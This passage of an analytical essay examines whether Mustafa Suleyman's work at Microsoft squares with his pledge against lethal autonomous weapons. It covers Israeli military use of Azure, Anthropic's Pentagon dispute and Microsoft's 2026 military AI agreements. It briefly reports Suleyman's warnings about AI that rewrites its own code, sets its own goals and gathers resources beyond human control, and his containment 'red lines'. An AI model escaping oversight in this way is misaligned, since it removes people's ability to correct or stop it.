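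The commitments, as Suleyman described them, cover how a company tests its models but not which customers it serves, so a developer could test a model thoroughly and then sell it to an army. Military sales were probably not a pressing question for Inflection, whose product, Pi, was a friendly chatbot for the public. He told the same audience that Pi was not meant to be a general-purpose system for others to build on.

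### Humanist superintelligence

When Suleyman joined Microsoft, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on its own. The companies revised the contract in the autumn of 2025, and Suleyman then formed a team to work on superintelligence. He set out his aims on 6 November in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025).

Humanist superintelligence is Suleyman's term for very capable AI that always works for people and stays under their control. He would rather build systems for particular fields than one that can do everything, and he wants real limits on their autonomy. His main examples are a personal AI companion, medical diagnosis and clean energy. He admits that neither he nor anyone he has met has a reassuring answer to how to contain an AI that keeps getting smarter than its makers. He wants AI that "can't open a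 Pandora's Box". The founders' 2017 letter used the same image for lethal autonomous weapons, but the phrase is common and Suleyman probably wasn't thinking of the letter.

The essay does not mention weapons or armed forces, and its principles do not settle whether Microsoft should help to build an autonomous weapon. Targeting software is highly specialised, and the army that owned it could have full control over it. But Suleyman says that people should reject any technology that fails to help humanity flourish, and a machine that finds and attacks people by itself is hard to reconcile with that or with limits on autonomy. A defence ministry would argue that it was using the weapon to protect people.

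A month later, Suleyman promised in a Bloomberg interview that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He called containment and alignment (getting an AI to care enough about people not to harm them) "red lines", and agreed that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence until the company was confident of controlling it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) summarised this on 11 December as a pledge to halt work that threatened people. Suleyman's wording is stricter, since a system can have the potential to run away long before it threatens anyone.

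This promise is more demanding than anything in the 2017 letter, but Suleyman named no outsider to judge whether a system had crossed the line. The promise covers what Microsoft develops, but the company also holds a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032.

The interviewer asked whether working at Microsoft had made him more relaxed about regulation. He said it had not, and that he still wanted the three kinds of governance he had proposed in 2023, including one based on arms control. According to the published text, his model for this was ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which he said "audits the progress that we are making". ICAN is a campaign group and doesn't audit anything, so he may have meant the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He saw no need for emergency rules. Autonomous weapons did not come up, and military customers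 came up only once, when the interviewer raised Israel's use of Microsoft's services for surveillance.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"* reported on a clip that circulated on Instagram. In it, Suleyman said that in five to ten years it would take "military-grade intervention" to stop an AI that could rewrite its own code, set its own goals, act autonomously and gather its own resources. He was talking about using armed forces to stop an AI, not about military uses of AI. Shehadi's *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* reported that on the BBC at the end of December, Suleyman again named self-improvement, self-chosen goals and complete autonomy as abilities that people probably couldn't control.

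His warnings in September 2026 were also about AI with aims of its own. He said it could become a "new silicon species" if people gave it objectives and resources, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026), and he argued against treating it as a conscious being with rights. Daws (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model ‘rights’*, reported his criticism that Anthropic risked losing control of its model Claude by training it to see itself as conscious. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that concerned autonomous weapons, but this criticism does not indicate which side Suleyman took. Microsoft filed a court brief in that dispute, but the brief is not a statement by Suleyman himself.

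In these interviews and essays, Suleyman sets out his views on the dangers of AI at length without treating autonomous weapons as a central case. He may have discussed them elsewhere while at Microsoft.

### Has his concern changed?

Suleyman's concern may always have been the same, that people must keep control of machines. The 2018 pledge says that no machine should decide to take a life. In 2023 Suleyman told the Council on Foreign Relations that people should be "highly restrictive" about how much agency they give AI, and in 2025 he wanted limits on its autonomy. On this reading, he talks less about weapons now because they are one instance of a larger problem.

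"Control" can mean that a weapon obeys its operator or that a person chooses whom it kills. Suppose a commander sends drones into a valley to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The drones stay in the valley, return when recalled and never alter their own code, so the commander controls them in the sense that matters for Suleyman's December 2025 promise. Yet no person has chosen any of the victims, which is what the pledge opposes. The promise is even further from the concern of the 2017 letter, because the despots and terrorists whom the founders feared would be using weapons that obeyed them.

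Alternatively, he may have come to worry less about what states do with AI and more about what AI might do by itself. That would explain most of what he has said at Microsoft, including his reversal in now presenting armies as a remedy. But it doesn't fit the earlier years well. His early presentation to the executives was about jobs, privacy and cyberweapons. In 2023 he was still writing about arms races and autonomous warfare, and in 2025 he still wanted governance based on arms control. His forecast hasn't changed much either. In 2023 he put AI with its own aims about a decade away, and in December 2025 he expected the dangerous abilities within five or perhaps ten years.

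The change in emphasis came after 2023, and his job explains a good part of it. At Inflection he was promoting a book about technology and the nation-state, and foreign policy experts asked him about China. By late 2025 he was starting a team to build superintelligence, and interviewers wanted to know whether it would be safe. He would have had reason to talk about runaway AI then even if his opinion of autonomous weapons had not changed since he signed the letter.

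## What Microsoft has supplied to armed forces since Suleyman joined

Microsoft sells cloud computing, software and AI to armed forces, but it hired Suleyman in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI business. His projects included building the Copilot assistant into Windows and adding conversational features to the Bing search engine, according to *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024). Other people were responsible for Azure, the cloud platform that armies rent, and for the contracts with defence ministries.

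In March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Suleyman told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou would take over Copilot and Suleyman would concentrate on building models. Suleyman wrote that these models would "help improve all our products across the company". The new job is narrower, but it may bring him closer to military customers, since a defence ministry is more likely to use a model that runs throughout Microsoft's software than a chatbot for the public.

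When Suleyman joined Microsoft, he almost certainly knew that it supplied armed forces. The company had set out its policy in *Technology and the US military* (2018), three months after he signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. By then it had worked with the Pentagon for four decades and was bidding for a large cloud contract. It promised American forces "the best technology that we create" and told employees who objected that they could ask to move to other projects. On autonomous weapons, it offered to join the public debate and argued that a company that left the military market would have less say in that debate. Microsoft's public commitment was the reverse of the promise Suleyman had worked under at DeepMind, which was to keep the lab's technology away from armies.

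### What the Israeli military did with Azure

The fullest evidence of how an army has used Microsoft's AI comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based partly on internal company data, reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. It also doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, so he had little or nothing to do with the rise in AI use up to that month.

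An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military collects phone calls and messages through mass surveillance and uses Azure to transcribe and translate them. He then searches the text, for instance for people giving each other directions, and checks what he finds against the military's own AI targeting systems to pinpoint a location. The military said that its analysts use AI to help identify targets, and that they examine each one independently with high-ranking officers. One officer had nevertheless seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew.

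In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises their findings. The system had reportedly been storing calls since 2022 and captured millions a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

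This is evidence of mass surveillance and, less directly, of help with choosing targets. Microsoft has accepted part of the reporting on surveillance, while the claims about targeting come mostly from officers and sources the reporters did not name. Neither involves a lethal autonomous weapon, because a person was involved between the computer's output and the strike.

It is less clear how much that person decided. Lavender is an Israeli military system that rates people as suspected militants. According to The Decoder, one source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person it flagged, mainly checking that the target was a man. The military says such systems assist analysts and do not replace human decisions. If the source is right, the approval was close to a formality. But Lavender belongs to the Israeli military, not Microsoft, and the 2018 pledge does not cover a strike that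 an officer has approved, even hastily.

### The protest at the anniversary

On 4 April 2025, Microsoft software engineer Ibtihal Aboussad walked up to the stage while Suleyman was presenting new Copilot features at the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration. She shouted that he claimed to care about using AI for good but that "Microsoft sells AI weapons to the Israeli military", according to *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025). She added that he and all of Microsoft had blood on their hands.

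"Thank you for your protest, I hear you," Suleyman answered, in O'Brien's account. Reuters' *Microsoft AI CEO's remarks interrupted by pro-Palestinian protester* quotes him as saying "I hear your protest, thank you." In both versions he was polite and conceded nothing, as one might expect from someone interrupted on a livestream, and neither reply shows what he thinks about military contracts. Microsoft fired Aboussad the following Monday, along with Vaniya Agrawal, who had interrupted a later part of the event.

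The term "AI weapons" overstated what the Associated Press had found two months earlier. Microsoft was selling transcription, translation, storage and access to language models, and the military connected these services to its own targeting systems. But the AP also found that they helped the military decide whom to bomb. Microsoft declined to comment on the AP's story.

### What Microsoft investigated

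Microsoft responded in May 2025, confirming that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation (Microsoft, 2025). It had also given the government limited emergency help to find hostages after the October 2023 attack. It said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

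The review behind that finding couldn't establish much about how the army chose its targets. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

The Guardian's report three months later led Microsoft to open a second review, with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) gave mass surveillance of civilians as the reason and did not mention targeting or weapons. He also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because it had promised not to look at customers' content.

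In a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), human rights groups asked the company to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

Suleyman discussed the episode with Bloomberg that December. He praised the Guardian's "very good reporting" and said the military's use was "clearly not in compliance with our terms of service". He said Microsoft had "removed the IDF [the Israeli military] from those servers" as soon as it became aware of the problem. His account makes the withdrawal sound quicker and broader than it was. Smith announced it seven weeks after the Guardian's report, it applied to one unit, and Microsoft continued to serve the ministry.

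Suleyman was more candid when the interviewer said that it was hard to trust such controls. He agreed, and said that the most Microsoft could do was audit these systems and, as quickly as possible, remove customers who broke its terms. But if Microsoft never looks at what the customer has stored, it can audit only its own records, such as bills and emails. In this case journalists found the problem after Microsoft's first review had missed it.

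Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, had left after an inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Soon afterwards, Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the September findings unchanged. Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It neither repeated nor retracted its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

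Microsoft still supplies the ministry. The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that the ministry has moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's refusal and Microsoft's brief

In the United States, the argument has been about autonomous weapons themselves. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had barred using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the law reserves for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems.

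Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Microsoft filed a brief the next day supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary halt. Most of the brief (Microsoft, 2026) is about disruption to business. Microsoft had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military and would have to start rebuilding them at once, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to win, whatever Microsoft's views on weapons.

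Microsoft did state a principle in the brief, writing that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to "put the country in a position where autonomous machines could independently start a war". Five pages later, it wrote that American AI should not be used to "start a war without human control". A spokesperson gave The Hill a version close to the later wording. GeekWire's *Microsoft's brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance* read the earlier statement as agreement with Anthropic on both points in dispute.

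Microsoft shared Anthropic's objection on surveillance, but its objection on weapons is much narrower because it covers only starting a war. It would not apply if the United States, already at war, sent a swarm of drones to find and kill enemy soldiers without human approval. Anthropic refused to allow such use, and the 2018 pledge opposes it. Microsoft's objection could also cover a case that Anthropic's does not, since a cyberweapon that retaliated automatically against a foreign power grid might start a war without selecting any person to attack.

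Microsoft may not have chosen the words with Anthropic in mind. Long before the dispute over Claude, it had written in its 2018 policy that no military "wants to wake up to discover that machines have started a war". It also presented the sentence in the brief as an example of its broader position that AI should serve "lawful and appropriately guarded" uses, so it may object to other uses as well. But it told the court that the government respected its position, at a time when the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on stricter terms. Perhaps the Pentagon shared the aim and objected only to a supplier enforcing it, or perhaps Microsoft was asking for very little.

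The dispute continues. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

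### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. SpaceX now includes Musk's AI company, xAI. DW reported that the deals left out Anthropic because of its restrictions on military use. Musk and Suleyman, the two most famous signers of the 2017 letter, therefore both work for companies on the list, though Suleyman does not run Microsoft.

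The War Department's (the Pentagon's other official name) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". This differs slightly from the "any lawful use" standard that Google had reportedly accepted a few days earlier, but both use the law as the limit. The word "operational" probably doesn't narrow the permission much, since most military activity counts as operations.

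The contracts may still set limits beyond the "lawful operational use" standard in the press release. Microsoft's standard terms, for example, require customers to keep AI under human oversight. If the Pentagon accepted that requirement for weapons, Microsoft's agreement would come close to banning autonomous ones. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

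Warren also pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon's own directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, and Warren asked whether it planned to change the directive. So if a supplier relies on the law to keep its AI out of such weapons, it leaves the decision mostly to its customer, the Pentagon.

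The announcement does not specify what Microsoft will provide or whether that includes any model from Suleyman's division. The Pentagon describes all eight firms as "frontier" AI companies, but the description reveals little because the group includes Nvidia, best known for its chips, and Oracle, best known for databases and cloud computing. Microsoft could be supplying servers, other companies' models, its own models, or some mix of these. The March brief makes servers alone seem unlikely, because by then Microsoft was already selling products containing Anthropic's technology to the military.

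Much of what the Pentagon buys from Microsoft is more ordinary. In the same month, it announced a $9.7 billion deal, made through Dell, for Microsoft services that few people would call support for autonomous weapons. Cook (2026), in *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal*, reports that the deal mostly combined software that the armed forces and intelligence agencies already used.

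### Does this work break the pledge?

Microsoft did not sign the 2018 pledge, so the question is whether Suleyman has broken it by supporting such weapons through his work.

The strongest case against Suleyman would start with the May agreements. Microsoft has agreed to supply AI for lawful military operations to a customer that wants autonomous weapons. No law forbids that customer to use them, and Microsoft's stated objection would not stop it. Suleyman builds models that are meant to improve everything Microsoft sells, and he defends the company's conduct in public. He also knows from the Israeli case that an army can use general-purpose tools in ways Microsoft prohibits, and that Microsoft may learn of it only from a newspaper, so he could hardly say that nobody could have foreseen what a military customer might do. Alex Turner's argument against the signers who stayed at Google and kept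 improving its models would then apply to him too.

The strongest argument that Suleyman has not broken the pledge is that it concerns one kind of weapon, and the evidence does not connect Microsoft with any weapon of that kind. The Israeli reports describe surveillance and target selection, with officers approving the strikes. The American agreements permit a wide range of uses, but that does not show which ones occurred. Suleyman did not run the business that made either set of contracts. The signers also cannot have meant that working for a military supplier was enough to break the pledge. By that standard, Suleyman would have broken it the day he signed, because he worked for a Google subsidiary and Google had sold the Pentagon AI for analysing drone footage.

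The second case is stronger on the present evidence. The first shows that Suleyman really risks supporting these weapons, and that Microsoft's safeguards might not detect it if he did, but it doesn't show that he has broken his promise. The second case depends heavily on how far his work is from the Pentagon's. If the military is using his division's models on its classified networks, with no limits beyond the law, he is more than a colleague of the people who sell to it. He would be in much the same position as the Google researchers whom Turner asked to explain themselves or leave.
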